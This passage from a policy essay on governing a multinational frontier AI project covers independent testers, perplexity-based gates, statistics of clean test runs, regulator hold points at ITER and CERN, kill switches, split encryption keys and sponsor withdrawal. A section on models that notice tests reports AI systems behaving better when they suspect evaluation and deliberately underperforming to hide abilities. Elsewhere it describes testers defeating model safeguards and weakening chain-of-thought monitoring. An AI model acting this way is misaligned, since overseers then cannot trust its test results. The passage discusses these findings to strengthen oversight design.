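Finally, a panel of experts reviews the safety case and gives a written opinion, and then the council votes. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members, with no more than three from one political party. A shared project could similarly allow no more than two panel members from one sponsor state. The voting rules suggested earlier require four of the five sponsors to agree to a release. The council could require all five when the panel advises against it. Refusing to release a model works only if the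 sponsors can prevent anyone from running it.

### Who should run the tests

| Tester | Access needed | Skill | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own staff | They already have it | Best knowledge of this model | Low, since a bad result delays their own work | Adds nobody new |
| One sponsor's AI institute | The model with and without its safeguards, training records, the right to retrain a copy | High in a few countries | Independent of the director, but not of its own government | One sponsor learns the model's weaknesses first |
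| A joint team from several sponsors | The same, under common security rules | Uneven | High, because members can check one another | More people from more countries |
| A private evaluator | The same, guaranteed by contract | High, often in one subject | Depends on who hires and pays it | Its staff may also work with competing developers |

The project's own staff should test first, because they can do it daily and know how they trained the model, but the council shouldn't rely on their results alone. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims in the AI industry still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or give to assessors they choose. If the project's director chose the testers, the council, like those companies' customers, would have to rely on tests controlled by the organization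 being tested.

Private evaluators can be very capable, but their contracts limit what others learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Evaluators in a shared project could give the council all the evidence, because the sponsors would own it.

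More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, including Brundage, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff and to be able to speak directly to its board. A developer should not own its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. Evaluators also need funding that continues after an unflattering report, so in a shared project the council should sign the contract and commit the money several years ahead. Anthropic has said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give several outside organisations similar access.

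The best government institutes can do things that few private evaluators can, including work with classified knowledge about weapons. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 leading models. Its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, and they measured how much effort this took. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A council can use such figures to compare one version of a model with the next, even when testers defeat the safeguards of both.

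The United States finished its own framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but companies take part voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A shared project can make testing compulsory.

The council should employ a joint team to run the tests that decide whether the project passes a gate, just as it employs the project's resident evaluators. The team could borrow specialists from the strongest institute and hire private evaluators for subjects that institute doesn't cover. EFAI could draw on INESIA and the Commission's AI Office, but the Commission helped to launch the lab, so the AI Office would be testing a project that its own institution sponsors. Adding testers from a country outside EFAI would help to offset that conflict of interest.

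### What the joint exercises found

Governments have some experience of testing models together. Their AI institutes formed a network in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

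The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and compared how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise in February 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It tested how well Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 followed safety rules in different languages.

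The third exercise, apparently the latest, dates from July 2025. Nine members took part, all except the United States. They tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and published the results without naming the models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two sets of tests.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Model A behaved safely in at most 57 percent of tasks in any language, and Model B in at most 35 percent. The best results in an earlier exercise, which tested conversation instead of agents, reached about 99 percent. The tasks and models differed, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

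The testers also checked whether other AI models could score the results. One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23 percent of the time and another about 28 percent. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient. If the first judge were more lenient in every disagreement, a model it scored at 90 percent would score about 67 percent with human reviewers. People can't read every result when a project runs thousands of tests, but they should check a random sample before every vote.

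The United Kingdom led the tests on hacking, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office, whose role the European Commission described in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task, and then varied them. Making the models' answers more random made Model F perform worse but hardly affected Model E. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt added almost no successes.

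Faults in the test computers were a bigger problem. Models ran into them on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Suppose a gate stops any model that completes at least 55 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model completes 50. If faults affected 40 percent of its failures, or 20 tasks, and it would otherwise have completed half of those, it would have scored 60 on working computers and the gate would have stopped it.

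The network wanted to improve methods, not to rate models, and it tested too few models to show how much institutes' results usually differ. All three exercises also seem to have used models that were already available, so we don't know whether institutes could agree on results for a secret model while an expensive project waited for them. In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and it plans to agree on more practices for testing agents. A shared project could adopt the guide and have two teams each run a complete set of tests on an older model. The difference between their scores would suggest how much margin the thresholds need.

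### Separating measurement from management

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate the risk from those who decide what to do about it. She starts from a 1983 report on hazardous chemicals by the US National Research Council. Managers have to weigh a risk against the benefits of taking it, and if they also estimate the risk, their wish for the benefits may influence the estimate. The council wanted to keep the two tasks distinct but didn't recommend separate staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in advanced AI justify having separate staff.

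Her team would work only on monitoring risk. At each gate, it would estimate the probability of every major kind of harm that moving to the next stage might cause, and forecast the risk several stages ahead. The board, the safety researchers and the project's leaders would decide what to do, and would meet regularly with the monitoring team. A separate audit team would look for ways the project's safety methods could fail, much as a team at Anthropic does for that company.

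In the US-only project she has in mind, the monitors and managers would ultimately serve the same administration. Monitors could be more independent of managers in a shared project, because the council could recruit them from different countries and pay them from a budget the director doesn't control. The monitors would still depend on the engineers for information, so they need their own right to see training records and question staff.

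The estimates will be uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no established method for forecasting an AI catastrophe and that experts disagree enormously. If the monitors' individual estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, the council should see the whole range, because an average would hide the disagreement.

Individual testers may also disagree with their own team. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panelists ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case.

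### A gate based on predicting text

A new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for, so a single measure of general ability would be useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict data, so developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

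To calculate log-perplexity, also called loss, software divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number is better. The geometric average of the probabilities is about 50 percent at a log-perplexity of 0.70 and about 51 percent at 0.68.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that small step, between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

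Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Competing companies may struggle to agree on these points, but a shared project's council can settle them for the project's own models.

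The council would have to act quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from Pachocki's data that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. The new rate is based on only a few months of models, so it could easily change.

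Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but he doubts that loss alone can serve as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

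*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example that strongly supports Kaplan's main objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. If a council had approved GPT-4o at a gate based only on loss, it would not have had to vote again on o3.

Pachocki himself acknowledged that the measure leaves out advances after pretraining and is hard to compare between labs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still think a limit would do some good and be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing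 safety case.

Models' losses are hard to compare partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their average losses per token would be 0.77 and 0.59, and the second would wrongly look much better. Testers can avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

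Another reason to track perplexity is that a falling score could mean one of the council's monitoring methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user draganover, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Overseers who rely on reading it would miss more.

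A shared project should use perplexity to decide when to run the full tests, but never to justify skipping them. Inspectors could measure it on secret text each time the project saves the weights, which would take little compute. The project should also run the full tests after a set amount of reinforcement learning, whatever the perplexity.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a joint team gives a model 300 opportunities to do something forbidden, and it never does. If the runs are independent and the model has a chance *p* of failing in each one, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Testers set this equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate that still fits the result at 95 percent confidence, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same answer.

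| Runs without a failure | The failure rate may still be | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A failure rate of 1 percent might be tolerable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it is help with a weapon. Ruling out rare disasters by testing alone would be very slow, so the safety case needs other evidence. If a separate safeguard catches 99 percent of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. This holds only if the safeguard is no more likely to miss the failures the model actually produces than other failures, and the 99 percent figure needs its own tests.

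The runs also have to be independent. If the team tests the model in 30 situations, ten times each, and the model always reacts the same way to a given situation, the team learns no more than it would from 30 runs. The limit is then 9.5 percent, even though the team can truthfully report 300 tests.

### Models that notice the test

All these figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real work for a test. If it fails at rate *q* in real use, it will fail in only (1 − *r*)*q* of the test runs. After 300 clean runs, *q* could still be as high as 1 percent divided by (1 − *r*). That is 2 percent if the model recognises half the tests and 10 percent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises 99 in 100, *q* could be nearly 100 percent, so the 300 runs provide almost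 no information about it.

Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Newer models are probably better at this, and Pachocki expects the problem to grow.

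There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but it became more likely to remark that someone was testing it. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it less aware of the test, it broke rules more often. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

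Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In one set of automated tests, the model said it suspected it was being tested about 13 percent of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, it misbehaved somewhat more often. If the model recognised only 13 percent of tests, the limit after 300 clean runs would rise only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. But it may have recognised others without saying so, and testers who only read its output can't count those.

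A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from AISI and elsewhere had one team prepare five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Briefly training a model on a correct example of the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, which caused false alarms. For a safety gate, a false alarm is much less serious than a missed ability. Testers need permission to retrain a copy of the model for this method, which developers may be reluctant to give.

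Retraining can expose a hidden ability, but it can't show how the model will behave when it detects no sign of a test. Testers can help with this by building more realistic tests from records of the project's own work. The council could also approve internal use for only three months at a time and have the joint team examine a random sample of what the model did on real tasks. If the model fails more often on those tasks than it did in the tests, its approval should lapse until the team can explain the difference.

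## Keeping the power to stop the project, and handling a sponsor that leaves

A council can refuse to approve a model, but its refusal matters only if someone can switch off the computers or block access to the model's weights. In a shared project, five kinds of actor could do this.

| Who | How | How fast | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council | Votes to halt a run or withdraw approval | Days, if it can meet at short notice | Anything a disobedient director keeps running |
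| An outside regulator | Refuses a permit or orders a halt | At once, if the project needs the permit to go on | Whatever the law doesn't cover |
| The host state | Sends in the police or cuts the electricity | Hours | Copies of the weights, which it could also keep for itself |
| A sponsor | Withholds money | Months | Models the project has already trained |
| Key-holders | Refuse to unlock the weights | The next time someone needs the key | Copies already unlocked |

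The council would normally stop the project by a vote, so it has to be able to vote at short notice. ITER's council meets twice a year, although any member or the director-general can ask for an extra session. An AI project also needs someone who can act before the delegates can meet. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency pauses that either the project's leaders or its technical staff could start. The staff's power is probably more useful, since they will usually see a problem first. A mistaken pause does little harm because training can resume from the last saved weights, so any engineer on duty could be allowed to pause a run. After a serious alarm, only the council should be able to restart the run.

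Withholding money gives a sponsor much less power to stop the project than it might seem. In late 2007 the US Congress cut that year's American contribution to ITER from the $160 million requested to about $11 million, and ITER carried on. In the five-sponsor example, if E left, the others would still have 92 million GPU-hours a year, enough for four large training runs. If A left, they would have enough for two. Neither departure would affect a finished model, because running it costs little compared with training it.

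### How France held up ITER

The best-documented case of an outsider stopping a jointly funded project is from 2022, when the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER assemble its reactor. ITER has the legal immunity of an international organisation, but Article 14 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. Under Article 12, its immunity does not weaken this duty. The council therefore cannot overrule the regulator on these subjects, even if all seven members agree.

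France authorised the ITER reactor by decree in November 2012. A year later the regulator, then called ASN, set several "hold points", stages of construction that ITER could not begin without ASN's approval. One was the assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped chamber for the fusion reaction, inside its outer vacuum container. ITER applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and ASN had one year to review the application.

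On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN (2022) told ITER's director-general by letter that assembly could not begin. Several of its objections concerned radiation. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum the design had to allow for. ITER's radiation maps did not properly account for materials that become radioactive when neutrons hit them, and it had not finished designing the shielding. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

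Other objections concerned weight. The tokamak building stands on a concrete slab 120 metres long and 80 metres wide. In 2014 ASN had let ITER pour the part that supports the tokamak, but asked it to prove, before installing any equipment, that the slab would not be overloaded. ITER's calculations left out recent design changes, the most severe earthquake the building had to withstand, and damage already visible on site, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings. The objections were connected, because extra shielding to protect workers would put more weight on the slab.

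ASN's last objection was about welding. The first two sections of the steel vessel had arrived with the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that ITER's methods for welding them and checking the welds would work. It urged ITER not to alter those sections in ways that would be hard to reverse, and recommended a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER applied again.

ITER played the letter down. Perrier (2022), the project's head of safety and quality, wrote in *The next step in ITER licensing* that hold points were customary and that ASN had asked for "some further clarifications". Perrier added that the refusal had not affected the schedule so far and that ITER hoped to supply the main answers by the middle of the year. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022) described the same letter as an order to halt assembly. Both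 accounts are partly right, because ITER could still prepare sections and even lower one into the pit, as it did in May 2022, but it could not weld them together.

Within months, ITER also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which fit tightly around the vessel sections. Engineers had planned to correct the vessel's dimensions in the pit, but the damaged pipes forced them to take the installed section out again, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. ASN reports that they removed it in 2023. In its report on 2022, the regulator also criticised "a lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of some manufacturing faults.

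ASN's refusal was clearly right on the evidence it had. It may also have kept ITER from welding defective parts together, although the second section was still months from being ready when the letter arrived, and ITER might have found the cracks before any welding began. ASN had put the hold point just before a step that ITER itself considered irreversible, and had given ITER the burden of proving that the step was safe.

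Nearly five years later, the hold point still seems to be in force. ITER now proposes to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase of operation to justify the next. ASN called this suitable for an experiment but warned that ITER might build the machine and then fail to justify the later phases. In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, ITER's current director-general, Barabaschi (2025), says that welding needs two sets of documents. ITER had delivered the set on radiation and the tokamak's supports, and planned to submit the set on the vessel in 2026. The regulator, called ASNR since a merger in 2025, also expected an application in 2026. Apparently, no approval has been announced.

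The relationship has since improved. In April 2026 the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure equipment rules, as ITER (2026) had requested, because magnetic forces strain it more than coolant pressure does.

But ITER has also changed its assembly method, which puts more pressure on the regulator. It now plans to position all nine sections before welding any of them, and seven were in place by the end of November. Each assembled section weighs about 1,100 tonnes, so a refusal in 2027 would cost ITER far more than the one in 2022 did. An AI project could create the same pressure by hiring staff and signing up customers for a model that its council had not yet approved. Safety gates should therefore also cover expensive preparations for the next stage.

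### Why CERN's regulator has less power

The same French regulator has a much weaker position at CERN, whose tunnels cross the border between France and Switzerland. Until 2010 each country had its own agreements with CERN, so different rules applied to the French and Swiss parts of the same machine. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) explains that the new agreement gave both countries a common legal basis for monitoring the whole site. The agreement took effect in September 2011.

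Under the draft agreement that CERN (2010) put to its council, CERN writes its own safety rules. The French and Swiss authorities then certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. The three sides meet at least twice a year and agree on a programme of inspection visits. After a visit, the authorities can make observations or requests, and CERN has to respond. The authorities issue permits for radioactive materials entering or leaving the site, but the agreement includes nothing like ITER's hold points. Either government may take "appropriate measures" for reasons of national security, including asking CERN to suspend operations. The president of CERN's council tries to settle any disagreement about what the agreement means, and if that fails, it goes to a single arbitrator.

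This is reasonable for a physics laboratory with a modest radiation hazard and a good record, but a frontier AI project would need the ITER model. A regulator that can only make requests depends on the director's goodwill, which is likely to be weakest when a competitor is about to release something better. The single set of rules in CERN's agreement is still worth copying, because a lab such as EFAI may use computers in several countries, and its managers could otherwise move risky work to wherever the local authority was most relaxed.

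Article 14's promise to obey the host's law put ITER under a regulator, ASN, because France already had nuclear safety laws and experts. The same promise would provide little oversight of an AI project if its host had no comparable law.

### Would the EU's AI Act apply to EFAI?

European states already have a law they might use, the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. EFAI could pass that threshold with a small part of a year's computing.

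It is less clear whether the Act would apply. It exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. EFAI calls itself a research lab, so most of its work would probably be exempt at first. But according to the Élysée announcement, its founders also want it to give rise to European technology companies. Once a start-up or one of the private partners offered customers a product built on an EFAI model, it would be hard to argue that the model served only research.

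If a lab committed to open science published a model's weights for anyone to use, that would normally count as putting the model on the market and end the exemption. The Commission's powers would begin only then, when they would be nearly useless, because it could order EFAI to take the file down but couldn't recall the copies other people had made. ASN, by contrast, could act before the irreversible step. The exemption may also cover a model that EFAI uses only for its own research, however capable it is.

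The fines would be a weak deterrent. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a non-profit lab with little income, that would be €15 million, about 1.5 percent of EFAI's starting budget, and the sponsors' taxpayers would pay some of it.

The Commission's conflict of interest as a backer of EFAI matters here too, because only the Commission can enforce these parts of the Act. Officials who ordered EFAI to withdraw a model would embarrass their own institution. ASN was in a better position at ITER. France had wanted the reactor and would suffer from the delay, but ASN was legally independent of the ministries that supported the project.

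EFAI's founders could fix much of this themselves. They could write into its statutes that the Act's duties for systemic-risk models apply from the start of any training run above 10²⁵ operations, even if the research exemption would cover it. The Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The founders could ask the Commission to always do this for EFAI, and to publish the experts' conclusions even when it decides to take no action.

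### When the host state takes over

A host state can stop the project faster than anyone else, but it is also the sponsor best placed to take it over. CERN's premises are legally inviolable (CERN, 2017), so the police may not enter without permission. EU law gives an EDIC no such general protection. Even inviolability would be a weak defence for a frontier model, because a government that thought the model decisive for its security might break the agreement and argue about it afterwards.

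EFAI's 11,400 chips would draw roughly 16 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, and the host could cut the power within minutes. This would stop a training run but leave the saved weights on disk. A host that wanted the model for itself would keep the power on and remove the foreign staff.

Forethought's plan for a US-led project would spread the data centres across the founding members' territory, with half in the United States, and give the leaders of every founding member access to "kill switches" that can shut them down. These measures are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI.

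The kill switches would have to work even against a state that controls the building. Its engineers could disable an ordinary remote switch by cutting the cable. A better design would make the chips stop unless they received a new coded permission from the other sponsors every few days, so cutting the cable would also stop the work. Today's chips are probably not secure enough for this, so for now kill switches would slow a seizure but not prevent it.

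Giving each sponsor its own switch also creates a risk of mistaken or malicious shutdowns. If each of five sponsors had a 2 percent chance of wrongly using its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent, rising to about 40 percent over five years. A sponsor could also threaten to use its switch to win an unrelated argument. The treaty could limit this by letting any one sponsor stop the machines for 14 days, after which work would resume unless the council voted to extend the pause. A sponsor should not be able to stop the machines twice for the same reason.

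### Splitting the key

Forethought also proposes encrypting the weights so that nobody can use them without a secret key, and dividing control among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

The standard way to divide a key is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The method relies on the fact from school algebra that *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

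Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five sponsors should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as *f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*². It gives A the value at *x* = 1, which is 50, and B the value at *x* = 2, which is 64. C gets 84, D gets 110 and E gets 142. Any three sponsors can work out the parabola and see where it crosses the axis. For A, B and C the calculation is 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Two sponsors cannot, because a parabola through both their points could cross the axis at any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders, so that the size of a sponsor's value gives no hint about the key.

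If *k* holders can unlock the weights, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to keep them locked.

| Pieces needed, out of five | Sponsors that could secretly run the model together | Refusals that block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If three pieces were enough to unlock the model, C, D and E could do so against the wishes of A and B, which pay 65 percent of the cost. If four were needed, D and E could together keep it locked, although they pay only 20 percent. Four seems the better choice for a dangerous model, because a locked model can be unlocked later but misuse may do permanent harm. The council would also need four states' consent for a release. Requiring all five pieces would be too risky, since losing one would make the weights unusable forever.

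Forethought's rule would require six of the nine founders to unlock the model. If each held one piece, the United States would need five other founders to join it, even though it has 52 percent of the votes. This is a far stronger check than the voting rules provide on ordinary decisions. The other eight could also unlock the model without the United States, which may make it less willing to sign.

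Shamir's method has well-known weak points, most of which engineers can fix. The computer that creates the key has all of it, but the holders can instead generate a key jointly so that no machine ever has the whole key. A holder could submit a false piece to spoil the result, but later versions of the method detect this.

A model is much harder to protect while it is running. Chips have to load the weights in usable form, and someone who controls the machines may be able to copy them from memory. Training also produces unlocked weights. A model has to stay unlocked for as long as it serves users, so a sponsor that regrets its consent can't take it back by withholding its piece of the key. The project could shorten this period by making the machines erase the key every week and requiring the sponsors to supply it again, but this wouldn't stop anyone who had already copied the unlocked weights.

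A split key is therefore good protection for stored models, such as an old version or one that failed its tests. It protects a model in daily use only as well as the security of the building and the chips allows.

### Russia at CERN, ITER and the space station

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, twelve days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, but scientific cooperation continued for much longer. Russia's five-year cooperation agreement renewed automatically unless one side objected, and the council let it run until 30 November 2024. This gave the experiments time to replace Russian equipment and staff. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN, while others kept it by moving to institutes elsewhere.

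CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that depends heavily on Russian money, so scientists employed there could keep working with CERN. Ukraine objected. The exception shows how a state can lose its own place in a project and still take part through an organisation it largely funds.

ITER did not remove Russia. Its treaty has no clause on expulsion, and senior Russian officials attended the council in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). Russia has made one of the reactor's six ring-shaped magnets and is making the domes for the exhaust system on the vessel's floor. Barabaschi writes that ITER is also using agreements with Japan and Russia to obtain at least 40 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. ITER has therefore increased its dependence on Russia.

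The space station partners had even less choice. Their agreement lets a partner leave on a year's notice but provides no way to expel one. In 2022 the station relied mainly on the Russian segment's engines to stay in orbit, and that segment used electricity from American solar panels. That July, the head of Russia's space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024. The following year NASA said that Russia had agreed to stay until 2028.

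CERN could separate from Russia because it did not need Russian help to run its accelerator, while the other two projects would have damaged themselves by doing the same. This probably mattered more than the wording of the treaties. An AI project's founders can avoid ITER's position by making sure that no sponsor is the only source of anything essential, including the project's main data centre. In the example, the project could survive losing a quarter of its computing, which would reduce it from four large runs a year to three, but losing the only building with enough connected chips for a large run might end it.

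### What Britain lost in Galileo

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signal, but it also broadcasts an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for armed forces, police and other government-approved users. Britain had paid about 12 percent of the programme's cost, and British companies had helped to build the satellites and the encrypted service. As a member, Britain had also supported rules that kept companies from non-member countries out of the most sensitive security work. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission applied the existing rule to British companies.

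In 2018 the EU moved Galileo's backup security centre from England to Spain. That November the British government said it would not rely on Galileo for defence because it could not have the access it wanted. It planned its own system, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, but abandoned the plan in 2020. Britain did not get back what it had spent on Galileo.

The EU could end Britain's access because a receiver needs current keys to read the signal, and the remaining members controlled the keys. A model's weights don't expire, so if every sponsor of an AI project receives a copy, a sponsor that leaves will still have a working model, and the others can only ask it to delete the file.

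The project could instead work more like Galileo, keeping the weights at a few guarded sites and letting sponsors use the model over a network. It could then end a departing sponsor's access within minutes. But every sponsor would depend on the states that host those sites, which could cut off a loyal partner just as easily. Two or three sites in different countries, each able to serve all the sponsors, would be a fair compromise, though the project would have more places to guard.

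### What the treaty should say about leaving

Under ITER's treaty, members could not give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. Notice given in December 2026 would take effect at the end of 2027. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already operating, its share of the cost of dismantling it.

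Locking sponsors in for ten years would be unwise for AI, because a sponsor may have good reasons to leave a project that it thinks has become dangerous. A year's notice is also too long if the departing sponsor can keep reading training plans and test results until the last day. Its access to secrets should end when it gives notice, while its duty to pay continues. This punishes honest departures a little, but it prevents a future competitor from watching the project for a year.

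The treaty should state that the weights belong to the project and that no sponsor may keep a copy after leaving. ITER's intellectual property rules would be a bad template, because members give one another irrevocable licences to use their inventions in public fusion research. When a sponsor leaves, the project also has to encrypt the weights with a new key, give the remaining sponsors new pieces of it, and destroy every copy encrypted with the old key. Otherwise, if five sponsors hold pieces of the key and four are needed to unlock the weights, one departure leaves exactly four sponsors, each with a veto. Re-encrypting a terabyte takes less than an hour on a good server, but finding all the old copies may take much longer.

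**Staff.** People who leave will remember the project's methods, and no contract clause can prevent that. The project can ask staff to accept a paid waiting period before they join a competing frontier lab. Staff on loan from the departing government should lose access at once. Those who want to stay could apply to become direct employees, subject to a new security check, as some Russian physicists stayed at CERN by changing employers. The check should cover who pays them and who could put pressure on their family, as well as their nationality.

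A sponsor that leaves should still pay its share of every contract the council signed while it was a member, including chip orders and leases, but not of later ones. Suppose a sponsor pays €50 million a year toward a five-year computing contract and leaves after two years. It would still owe €150 million, less its share of whatever the project earned by reselling unneeded computing time. The treaty should also keep the sponsor responsible for harm done by models it voted to release. Otherwise, it could approve a risky model and leave before anything went wrong.

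If a sponsor lends time on a national supercomputer, the machine will stay in that country regardless of the treaty's terms. The project should keep current encrypted copies of its weights and data at another site, and should be able to erase the copies on the departing sponsor's machines. The space station agreement is a useful precedent because it requires Canada, if it withdraws, to hand over the drawings, software and spare parts that the United States would need to keep operating the Canadian equipment. An AI treaty could similarly require a departing sponsor to deliver its promised computing hours until the current training run ends, or to pay for the same amount elsewhere.

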